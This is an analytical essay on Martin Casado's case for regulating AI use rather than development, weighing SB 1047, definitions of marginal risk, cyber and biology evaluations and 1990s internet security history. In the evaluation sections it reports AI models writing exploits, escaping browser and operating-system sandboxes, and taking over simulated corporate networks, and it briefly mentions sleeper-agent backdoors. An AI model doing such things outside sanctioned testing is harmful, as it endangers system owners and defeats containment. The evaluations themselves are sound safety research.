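# Martin Casado's Argument for Regulating AI Like the Internet, Only for Demonstrated Marginal Risk

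## Casado's argument and the dispute over SB 1047

Martin Casado is a computer scientist and a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In 2024 he became one of the most prominent opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. He argued that AI is software and that decades of law already govern software. In his view, legislators should add to that law only when someone has shown a marginal risk, meaning a danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. He cites the early internet as a precedent. He says it brought real and novel dangers, and that the United States responded with use regulation (rules on what people and companies do with a technology) rather than development regulation (rules on how companies build, test or release it).

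Casado draws the precedent partly from his own career. He did security work at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and then went to Stanford for a doctorate in computer networking. There he helped create and teach a course on cybersecurity policy with William Perry, a former defense secretary under President Clinton. Before he turned to investing, he cofounded Nicira, a networking company that VMware later bought.

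### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Casado complained that August that it was a moving target. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) supports this, listing at least six amended versions between May and 22 August. Some of the best-known objections concern clauses that are not in the final text. For example, in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, a16z (2024) objected to a requirement that company officers certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury.

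That final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's examples were a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision. The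 developer could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill required developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2026, provide a signed statement of compliance, and report any safety incident within 72 hours. The state's Attorney General could sue. The standard throughout was reasonable care, which TheZvi's *Guide to SB 1047* points out is the default in common law. A developer did not have to prove a model safe or prevent every harm.

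Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were the hard case. In August, Casado summarised the bill as reaching open source only where someone spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning (training an existing model further). This was partly right, since anyone who fine-tuned a covered model at that cost, using at least 3×10^25 operations, became the developer of a new covered model and took on its duties. But the original developer kept duties too. Its safety protocol had to address what others might do to the model after release, including removing its safeguards. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so releasing a model's weights did not automatically breach it. Still, a company cannot take back weights it has released, so it would have had to judge beforehand how others might use or modify the model.

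The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate on 29 August by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### How the argument took shape

Casado was objecting to AI regulation before SB 1047 was introduced. In late October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used in training. Days later a16z sent Biden a letter of protest. The Press Herald reported that the signatories included the heads of the AI startups Replit and Mistral. It also quoted Casado as saying that reporting duties would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop and could affect open source.

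A month later he gave a written statement to a Senate forum on AI risk. In the statement, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado (2023) defended open source as good for security, competition and academic research. He presented the internet as a triumph of open source but not yet as a precedent for regulators, and he did not use the phrase "marginal risk". He also wrongly said that recent advances had solved the "blackbox" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model reaches its conclusions. Researchers are still working on that problem.

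Casado first made the full argument in mid-2024, in a long interview with Nathan Labenz for Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*. He repeated it in August on Sriram Krishnan's *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, a podcast recorded about a week before the Assembly vote, and again that autumn at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference. The most compact version is *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024), an essay that *Fortune* published on 14 December 2024. In it, he defined marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy, a narrower idea than added risk.

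Put together, these statements yield an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is software.
2. Existing law already regulates software.
3. The internet brought demonstrated new dangers, and the United States still chose rules on uses.
4. AI has shown no comparable danger.
5. Therefore rules on AI development are premature, and they would be costly for startups and open source.

### The premises

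Casado's main argument for treating AI as software is that nobody can define the difference between them. He told Cognitive Revolution that the definitions in proposed rules were broad enough to cover all non-trivial software. SB 1047's definition is broad, covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. But the bill would have imposed duties only where cost and compute thresholds were also met, and those thresholds are fairly precise.

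Labenz suggested that AI differs in kind from earlier software because developers train models instead of writing them line by line, and often do not know what a model can do even when they release it. Casado replied that the builders of the internet had not understood their creation either; early engineers worried that congestion might bring down the whole network. Labenz then raised "sleeper agents", models with hidden malicious behavior. Casado compared them to backdoors in ordinary compiled programs, which no general method can detect, and asked what a model could do that such a program could not. These replies fairly answer the claim that unpredictability is new to computing, but they do not show that existing law handles it well, which the second premise requires.

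To support that premise, Casado pointed to cars, aircraft and medical devices, which all contain a lot of regulated software. Labenz noted that those regimes require extensive testing before a product goes on sale, which looks similar to what SB 1047 required. Casado's response is that such rules depend on where the software is used, so a computer in an aircraft has to meet aviation rules, while a general-purpose computer does not. The a16z letter instead listed federal crimes that already cover weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Those statutes punish the attacker, whereas SB 1047 was aimed, before any attack, at the company whose model helped the attacker, so the two overlap less than the letter implies.

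Casado cites two dangers of the internet. One is the Morris worm, a program that disabled computers across the early internet. The other is what he calls asymmetry, the idea that the country relying most on computer networks is the most vulnerable to attack through them. He reasons that if dangers like these did not justify rules on developing the internet, then hypothetical dangers cannot justify rules on developing AI. This inference depends on his history being right and on AI resembling the internet in the relevant way.

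Casado sets a demanding test for a comparable danger in AI. A new rule needs evidence that, as he told Krishnan, "this changes what you can do relative to software connected to a network". He applies the test to a scam call his parents received while he was in Japan. The caller posed as him and said he was in prison, and his father was on his way out of the door with $10,000. Casado blamed an AI voice clone and posted about it, but the police told him that they knew the gang and that the caller was a person muffling his own voice. He concluded that people credit AI with powers that ordinary criminals already have, and that even an AI able to do the same would not be a fundamental change. The story supports the first point. The second depends on what counts as a fundamental change, since a machine that could make the same call to a million families would greatly increase the number of victims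 without creating a new type of crime.

Casado's conclusion rests on two arguments. The first is that legislators cannot know whether a rule covers a new risk if they cannot say what that risk is. The second is that the bill would burden startups and open-weight developers. Casado said that $100 million is not much money in AI, even for startups, and that unclear liability would discourage companies such as Meta from releasing the open-weight models on which startups and academics build. The bill's text provides a real basis for the concern about open-weight models, but less for the concern about startups. The letter from a16z observed that many startups had raised well over $100 million to train models, but the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, not the money a company had raised.

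Casado also rejected the compute threshold, arguing that a model's size is unrelated to its danger. Someone could spend $1 million training a model on classified information and get something very dangerous, he said, or spend $100 million and get something benign. A threshold would miss the first model. Krishnan defended the threshold more modestly, arguing that the largest models are the most sophisticated and few companies can afford them, so a small set of checks could apply to those few. Casado answered that industry had caught up with the executive order's figure of 10^26 operations within a year and a half. But the order was then ten months old, and his own firm's letter, written the same month, named three models above 3×10^25 operations, a level less than a third of the order's figure.

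### His stake in the outcome

Casado has a direct financial interest in AI regulation, which he has acknowledged. In the letter, a16z says it manages funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. On the podcast, Casado called his view of the $100 million threshold "fairly biased" because he works with private companies that will train models on that scale. After the veto he went further, saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). Although he had been driving the conversation about SB 1047, he added that he should be one voice in it and should not drive it.

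An interest of this kind is a good reason to check Casado's claims, especially those that rest on what he alone has seen. For example, he told Krishnan that every founder he had spoken to opposed the bill, but founders who talk to a16z are not a random sample. His interest is not a reason to think his premises are false, because whether AI gives attackers something new does not depend on who gains from the answer. Casado was less careful to separate motives from arguments when he discussed his opponents. He traced the bill to billionaire donors and dismissed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of its best-known supporters, as Canadian academics who would not have to live with the consequences, but neither point rebuts his opponents' arguments.

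### What Casado would regulate now

Casado does not oppose all new rules. Asked on the podcast for an alternative, he said he would first fund research into marginal risk and, if that might come too late, regulate applications. He named child sexual abuse material, the exposure of personal data held in models, and deepfakes, which he thought could have political and social consequences. He noted that none of these depends on a model's size. He also had no objection to AI companies adopting their own safety policies, as long as regulators did not impose them on everyone else. In the *Fortune* essay, Casado judges that American limits on chip exports have probably helped the country, if only modestly. Those limits control who may have the hardware, regardless of how they intend to use it, so not all the rules he counts as successes are rules on use.

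Casado conceded more on liability than his slogans suggest. Labenz had tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI and found that it could run a convincing phishing conversation, coaxing personal details out of a target. He asked whether Meta should be liable if it released an open model that would do the same and somebody used it to hurt people. Casado said no, unless the developer had purposely trained the model for malicious behavior. He compared general models to security tools such as Nmap and Metasploit, which both defenders and criminals use to find or exploit weaknesses in computers. He regarded his exception as stricter than the internet precedent, because the law had not held even the makers of purpose-built exploit tools liable.

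Labenz then turned to calling agents, services that telephone a person and hold a conversation on a customer's behalf. Casado first asked why the telephone company should not be liable too. Labenz maintained that a company selling an autonomous service should make sure it refuses egregiously criminal requests. Casado called that "totally fair", but immediately limited his agreement to services that have done nearly all the work of a crime and are primarily used for crime, which would exempt most calling-agent companies. Even so, he had accepted a duty to build a safeguard into a product before anyone misuses it. He therefore seems to draw the line between general models and finished products, which "use versus development" describes only loosely.

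### What he kept in 2026

The distinction between regulating use and regulating development became the firm's official position in January 2025 with Perault (2025), *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, by its head of AI policy. A year later Casado joined Perault and the firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, on a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026). The argument still rested on the premises that AI systems are "just computer systems", that the internet shows how to regulate them, and that nobody has demonstrated a risk that today's computers do not already pose. Casado allowed that rules on development could make sense if someone showed that a method of building AI was itself damaging, for instance because it produced something nobody could contain. When Perault offered a model made for fraud as an example, Casado said this would count as use. In 2024 he had treated the same sort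 of case as an exception for developers, so his category of use had grown.

His account of the harm done by regulation had changed more. He now argued that regulatory uncertainty was keeping American companies from releasing strong open-weight models and that Chinese models were taking their place. Among the startups pitching to him that used an open model, he estimated that about 80 percent used a Chinese one. He also described an investor who had withdrawn an offer to a startup within the previous two weeks for fear of what regulators might do. Casado granted that regulation was only part of the explanation and mentioned copyright lawsuits as another part. He objected more to uncertainty than to any particular rule, and a settled rule would also reduce uncertainty.

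Casado relied, as he had in 2024, on Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, for the claim that marginal risk remains an open research question. Song does hold that view, and told Brice that there was "a madness about AI regulation". But the policy proposal she coauthored also calls for more transparency about how companies design and develop their models. SB 1047 would have partly met that demand by requiring developers to publish safety protocols.

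## What counts as marginal risk, and whether AI has shown it

Whether AI has shown a marginal risk depends on the definition, and Casado's differs from that of the academics he invokes. He uses the term only for a new class of risk, such as self-spreading worms, which he told Cognitive Revolution were impossible before the internet. By his definition, a danger that people could already cause by other means does not count, no matter how much easier AI makes it to cause.

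*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets a lower threshold and counts any increase in risk over a baseline, such as web search or closed models, as marginal risk. Dawn Song, the Berkeley researcher whom Casado relies on, co-wrote it. The paper examines only whether releasing a model's weights makes deliberate misuse worse, using a six-step method adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The table applies those steps to the phone call that Casado's parents received from a human impostor.

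| Step | What the analyst sets out | The call to Casado's parents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | A gang poses as a relative in prison and asks for cash |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without the model | Human imitators already do it, and the police knew this gang |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now | Police work, and a call to the real relative, which saved the $10,000 |
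| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What the model adds, given steps 2 and 3 | Nothing here, because the caller was a person |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether old or new defences can absorb the addition | Calling the relative works against a machine too, but a flood of calls could overwhelm the police |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the analysis takes for granted | The cost of automated calls, their success rate, and how quickly families learn to check |

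The call itself is therefore not evidence of marginal risk under either definition. Whether AI could make such scams worse is a separate question, and the two definitions can give different answers to it, as an invented example shows. Suppose one call in 1,000 succeeds and each success brings in $5,000, so the average call earns $5. If a human call costs $5, the scam only breaks even. If an automated call costs $0.05, the average profit is $4.95 per call. A million automated calls would cost $50,000 and take $5 million from 1,000 families. Better defences would also do less to deter the automated scam, because it would break even at one success in 100,000 calls rather than one in 1,000.

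Kapoor and colleagues would count this as a large marginal risk. Casado would not, because the crime is the same. But his own example, the computer worm, doesn't fit that distinction well. People could already break into computers one at a time, and the worm automated this. A large enough increase in scale may therefore create a new class of risk.

The paper examined seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. It stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, but it meant that they could not demonstrate an added risk on their own. That is different from showing that the added risk is low, so the paper does not establish that open-weight models are safe.

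Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of two kinds of misuse. They judged it low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers and defenders had long had tools for it, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open models had made them much easier for non-experts to produce and had already led to "clear, demonstrated harm". On the broader definition, researchers had therefore demonstrated a marginal risk almost ten months before Casado's essay appeared.

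### The choice of baseline

A measurement of added risk also depends on the baseline. On his podcast, Sriram Krishnan challenged people to show him something a model could do that a college student could not do on Google. Casado's baseline was software connected to a network, which is harder for a model to exceed because what a networked computer can do depends on who is using it. When Labenz suggested that a malicious model might search a victim's files more intelligently than ordinary malware, Casado replied that attackers already send what they steal to people who analyse it. If the baseline includes as many skilled people as an attack needs, a model adds nothing until it can do something that no group of people can. The first of the six steps avoids this problem by specifying the attacker and the attacker's resources, so that the comparison is between, for example, what a lone amateur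 can do with the model and without it.

Using last year's models as the baseline creates a different problem, because each step can look negligible while the total grows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At that rate, a model released two months after its predecessor would be only about 19 percent more capable, but capabilities would grow eightfold in two years. Open-weight releases make this worse because nobody can recall the weights, so a dangerous model becomes one of the existing tools against which analysts measure the next model.

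The choice of baseline can remove a risk from the analysis. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) compare open release with proprietary release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the Chinese AI developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't measure how large the risk is under either kind of release. They also advise setting more cautious capability limits for open-weight models, because developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. A developer can therefore accept marginal risk as the right measure and still favour checks before release.

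SB 1047 also had a baseline. The final text excluded from "critical harm" any harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain from sources other than a covered model, such as a Google search. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause the harm. Because the baseline left out information available only from covered models, it would not have risen each time a developer released another very large model.

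This answers part of Casado's complaint that the bill's authors had not identified a marginal risk. They wrote a version of the test into the definition of harm and left developers to apply it to each model. But the first exclusion covered only information. A model that carried out an attack itself would not have been exempt just because skilled people could have done the same. Casado's objection also still holds for the duties to test models and publish safety protocols, which depended on a model's size and cost and so would have taken effect before anyone had shown that a particular model added any risk.

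### What Casado expected in 2024

Casado expected little danger from large models partly because of how he thought they worked. He told Labenz that they average over their training data, which makes them good at common tasks and less accurate where data is rare. On Krishnan's podcast, he concluded from this that a large general model is safer than a small one trained on sensitive data for a harmful purpose. As an example, he cited reports that AI had invented a new neurotoxin. His colleague Vijay Pande, a Stanford professor, had looked at the components and found that all were already highly toxic.

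He also expected models' progress to follow a sigmoid, a curve that rises steeply and then levels off, and thought it was already slowing. He predicted that AI agents would get about 80 percent of the way and that people would then redesign websites to suit them. He did not claim that models could produce nothing new, and he expected machines to do much better than people in areas with fixed rules, such as chess and arithmetic. But he doubted that a model good at one such thing would be good at another. When Labenz mentioned a report that GPT-4 had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, Casado said he had seen it. He compared arguing by one anecdote after another to debates about intelligent design, and asked for a theory instead.

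Progress in cyber capabilities has not levelled off. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and The Decoder reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend. Casado could reply that hacking, like chess, has clear rules, since a program either crashes or does not, and a model can check its own work. That would fit his theory, but it would not be reassuring, because some of the areas with clear rules are dangerous. The evidence is stronger against his view that danger comes from narrow training. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software, and the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

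Casado's claim that danger is unrelated to compute was too strong, though he had a point about thresholds. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving on simulated attacks as testers let it generate more text, up to their limit of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). The extra computation made the model more dangerous, but it took place when the model was used, and a threshold for training compute does not count it.

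### The evidence on cyberattacks

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, in April 2026. It initially gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of exploit writing alone. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and the team asked each model to turn those flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

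A broader test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. The team graded the worst crash a model could cause on a five-tier scale, where the fifth tier gives an attacker full control over what the program does. Opus 4.6 reached the third tier once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier on ten targets, all fully patched.

Who could do this, and at what cost, matters just as much for marginal risk. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run their own code on a remote machine, left it overnight, and had a complete working exploit by morning. The company also searched for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker remotely crash any machine running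 OpenBSD.

AISI tested whether Mythos Preview could combine such skills to take over a simulated corporate network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73 percent of the time on separate expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control system. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version solved the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three.

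Some experts thought the alarm excessive. The security researcher Bruce Schneier said in The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* (2026) that many smaller models were just as capable. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model an incremental improvement and noted that Anthropic had tested it with sandboxing switched off. A sandbox keeps a compromised program away from the rest of the computer, so testing without one limits what the Firefox result shows. But Carlini and colleagues report that in another case the model combined four flaws to escape the sandboxes of both a browser and the operating system.

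Schneier's comparison is hard to reconcile with the results on exploits. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, a skill it distinguishes from finding flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and assemble those into a complete attack.

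On the broader definition, this is strong evidence of marginal risk from attackers with little skill. It is less clear how much of that risk remains once defenders respond. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The same abilities also help people fix software. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from automated flaw discovery as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. With Mythos Preview, the first assumption held because Anthropic chose to restrict access. A lack of attacks using the model would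 therefore be poor evidence that it adds little risk.

AI has probably still not shown marginal risk by Casado's definition, since skilled people already break into networks. But a definition that excludes Mythos Preview would also exclude almost any increase in the number of people who can carry out such attacks.

### The evidence on biology

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Early studies mostly compared what people could learn from a model with what they could learn online, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two that found no significant difference. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker still has to do the laboratory work.

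Hong and colleagues (2026) tested that work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The trial measured uplift, the improvement in a person's ability to do a task when given an AI model. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is the best evidence here for Casado's position because it measures what people accomplished rather than a model's knowledge. However, a trial of this size can miss a modest uplift, and the result is weak evidence about later models.

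In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known rather than novel weapons. This is compatible with the trial's result, because the trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, while the system card gives a developer's judgement of a model from more than a year later. Anthropic's decision is a reason for caution, but not the kind of demonstration Casado asks for. Repeating the trial with current models would come much closer.

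### What would change Casado's mind

Casado told Labenz he would support action against a single mechanism with massive destructive power. He meant processes that grow exponentially, such as a nuclear chain reaction or a replicating organism, and said computers had shown nothing similar. He also said that a demonstration of malware with its own intelligence might warrant a discussion, but that replacing the people who analyse stolen data was "at this point science fiction". Less than two years later, Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network without a person guiding each step. Casado was talking about software that runs on the victim's own computer, which AISI did not test, but the result is close enough to justify the discussion he offered.

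On a16z's podcast in January 2026, Casado allowed an exception for a development method whose product nobody could contain, on the condition that someone show the risk did not exist with today's computers. Even then, he said only that "you may have the conversation" about regulating development. The Mythos Preview tests do not meet that condition, because the model attacked when people told it to. A search found no public response from Casado to Mythos.

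The US government has since intervened in the release of models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the events. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The withdrawal supports Casado's premise that existing law already reaches AI, but it also shows that existing law can restrict a model itself, regardless of how people use it. The withdrawal also created the kind of uncertainty that Casado says harms startups most.

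a16z published *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) less than four weeks after Anthropic's models returned. In that conversation, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it, and that existing laws may already address many of its risks. The first argument is stronger for biology, where the best trial found no clear effect, than for cyberattacks, where AISI has measured models' abilities since 2023. The second depends on which laws he means. Anthropic's own decision to restrict access, not a law against hacking, gave defenders time to fix their software first.

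## What internet and computer-security policy did in the 1990s

Casado's historical premise is that the early internet caused real damage of a new kind, and that the United States, after years of debate, chose to regulate applications and industries but not "the math and the computer science." Documents from the period support most of the first claim, though not what he says about hospitals. The second claim describes policy on online commerce and network security fairly well, but it omits encryption, wiretapping, copyright and computer exports.

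### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, or self-copying program, from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. The worm could enter a machine through a bug in a mail program, through a bug in a program for looking up users, by guessing passwords, or through a feature that let people move between "trusted" machines without a password.

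Morris did not want the worm to slow computers down, so he made it check each machine for an existing copy. An administrator could have blocked it by making a machine always report that it had one. Morris therefore had the worm copy itself anyway after every seventh such report, but he underestimated how often it would check. A machine that reported a copy 70 times would gain ten extra copies, all competing for its processor. Many machines slowed to a halt or crashed.

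Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, investigated the worm. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) says the well-known figure of 6,000 infected computers came from applying MIT's estimated infection rate of 10 percent to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users estimated between 1,000 and 3,000. The worm destroyed no files, and experts, mostly at universities, removed it from most sites within two days. But some warned that with slight changes it could have erased files or secretly altered them for weeks. The worm was also new, as Casado says, because no earlier program had spread across a network without human help.

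Morris's prosecution supports Casado's view that existing law could cope. GAO had doubted this because no federal statute dealt specifically with such programs and nobody had tested the closest one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, against them. But a jury convicted Morris under that act. He appealed, arguing that he had not intended any damage, but the Second Circuit held that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Congress still amended the act in 1994 to deal directly with people who transmit harmful code.

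The government's other response was also light. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, with five staff and more than 100 specialists on call. CERT could make recommendations but had no authority over anyone. The government did not require software makers to fix the two bugs either, and GAO heard complaints that several still had not done so more than a month later. Officials at one large vendor said a single fix could require about 12 versions and cost millions of dollars to distribute. GAO recommended a group of federal agencies to coordinate internet security but did not propose legally requiring vendors to repair their products.

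### Hospitals and critical infrastructure

Casado told Cognitive Revolution that attacks in this period took out hospitals and affected patients. On Sriram Krishnan's podcast, he said the Morris worm took out critical infrastructure. The Second Circuit lists "medical research facilities" among the affected sites, along with universities and military sites. GAO names mainly universities and government laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore, where Casado later worked, and says the worm did not reach classified or operational military systems. Neither account describes harm to patients or a failure of power or telephone networks.

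Viruses got into hospitals in those years, but the evidence points to disks more than to the internet. In autumn 1988 a virus infected computers at three Michigan hospitals, where it added nonexistent patients and garbled names on records. It delayed diagnoses but harmed nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Virus Hits Hospital Computers*, which did not explain how it got in. A year later somebody mailed at least 10,000 diskettes that offered information about AIDS and carried a destructive program. Hospitals from London to Stockholm reported damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Data Disk Has PC-Damaging Virus*. *Investigation of a computer virus outbreak in the pharmacy* examined infections at a teaching hospital in 1991 and found that users had brought in outside diskettes in all five infected cases, compared with five of 13 uninfected ones.

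The attacks Casado describes are easier to find after the 1990s. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre in the United States, and disabled a safety display at a nuclear power plant in Ohio. Casado began his doctorate that year, so he may be conflating the two periods. The dates matter because the country had mostly chosen light rules before anything so serious happened, while Casado argues that it chose them despite having seen hospitals and infrastructure fail.

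### Asymmetry

The documents support Casado better on asymmetry. In 1996 President Clinton set up the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection to study threats to services such as electricity, banking and telecommunications. Its 1997 report, *Critical Foundations*, reported that the United States had close to half of the world's computer capacity and 60 percent of internet assets, and called the country the "most dependent user of information technology". An attacker needed only a personal computer and a telephone line, and American military power, which had deterred other enemies, offered little protection.

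The commissioners found no evidence that a crippling attack was coming. They recommended action anyway, writing that "Waiting for disaster would prove as expensive as it would be irresponsible." In *Statement of Robert T. Marsh* (1997), their chairman told a House subcommittee that the proposals addressed "a problem that lies in the future". They were recommending policy for a harm that nobody had yet demonstrated, an approach Casado rejects for AI.

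But their remedies were the sort Casado favours. Marsh argued that partnerships between industry and government would work better than legislation or regulation. The commission wanted companies to share information about threats through trusted channels. It also wanted the government to double its spending on research into protecting infrastructure to $500 million a year, then raise it by 20 percent annually for five years.

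Clinton adopted much of this approach in May 1998. The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998) gave the country five years to become able to protect its critical infrastructure from deliberate attack. Every federal agency had to write a plan for its own systems within 180 days and carry it out within two years. Participation was voluntary for private companies, and the government would regulate only after "a material failure of the market". The Congressional Research Service (2001) described the private sector's part as a dialogue with government.

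The government's response to asymmetry is a good precedent for Casado's preference for voluntary measures, but a poor one for waiting until someone demonstrates a risk. The government acted on a forecast and chose measures whose burden was small enough for a forecast to justify.

### Commerce, content and security tools

The clearest evidence for Casado's reading is the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which the White House published in July 1997. It called for the private sector to lead and for governments to avoid new and unnecessary rules. It also warned that rules written for a specific technology would probably be out of date by the time governments passed them, an objection Casado now makes to AI rules. Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow these principles (The White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

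Congress had already protected internet companies from one large source of liability. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, a website or internet provider is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. A person defamed by a post can sue whoever wrote it but generally not the site. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply. Casado wants to divide responsibility for AI in a similar way. But Congress changed existing law to create this division for online speech. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's message, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to overturn that ruling.

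Casado's other example is security tools such as Nmap and Metasploit. He told Cognitive Revolution that people argued at length about them before the country decided to pursue the criminals who misused them. He cited no statute or case, but the history broadly supports his account. Nmap, released in 1997, and Metasploit, released in 2003, both remain freely available, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly targets people who break into or damage computers.

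Casado went too far in saying that people could release even purpose-built exploit tools without liability. Since 1968 federal law has banned making or selling devices whose design makes them primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 similarly prohibits trafficking in tools that break the digital locks on films, music or software if the tools are designed primarily for that purpose, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for breaking locks. A person can violate this ban without copying anything. In 2001 the appeals court that had upheld Morris's conviction also upheld an order under the act forbidding a hacker magazine to post a program that decrypted DVDs.

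This ban came from the same policy as the hands-off approach to commerce. In the 1997 Framework, the White House announced that it was drafting a law to carry out two new copyright treaties, which required legal protection for such locks. Congress included exceptions for encryption research and security testing, so the ban did not outlaw tools like Nmap. But it did restrict which tools people could make and distribute, even if no one had misused them. The copyright and wiretapping laws had already made a distinction similar to Casado's exception for models purposely trained to do harm, which he thought went beyond the internet precedent.

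### Encryption and wiretaps

The government also restricted encryption exports, classing strong encryption as a munition until the end of 1996. Americans could use any encryption within the country, but companies could generally export mass-market products only with keys of 40 bits or less. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles that number. In 1995, a researcher in France found the 40-bit key protecting a Netscape message in eight days, using ordinary workstations for much of the work.

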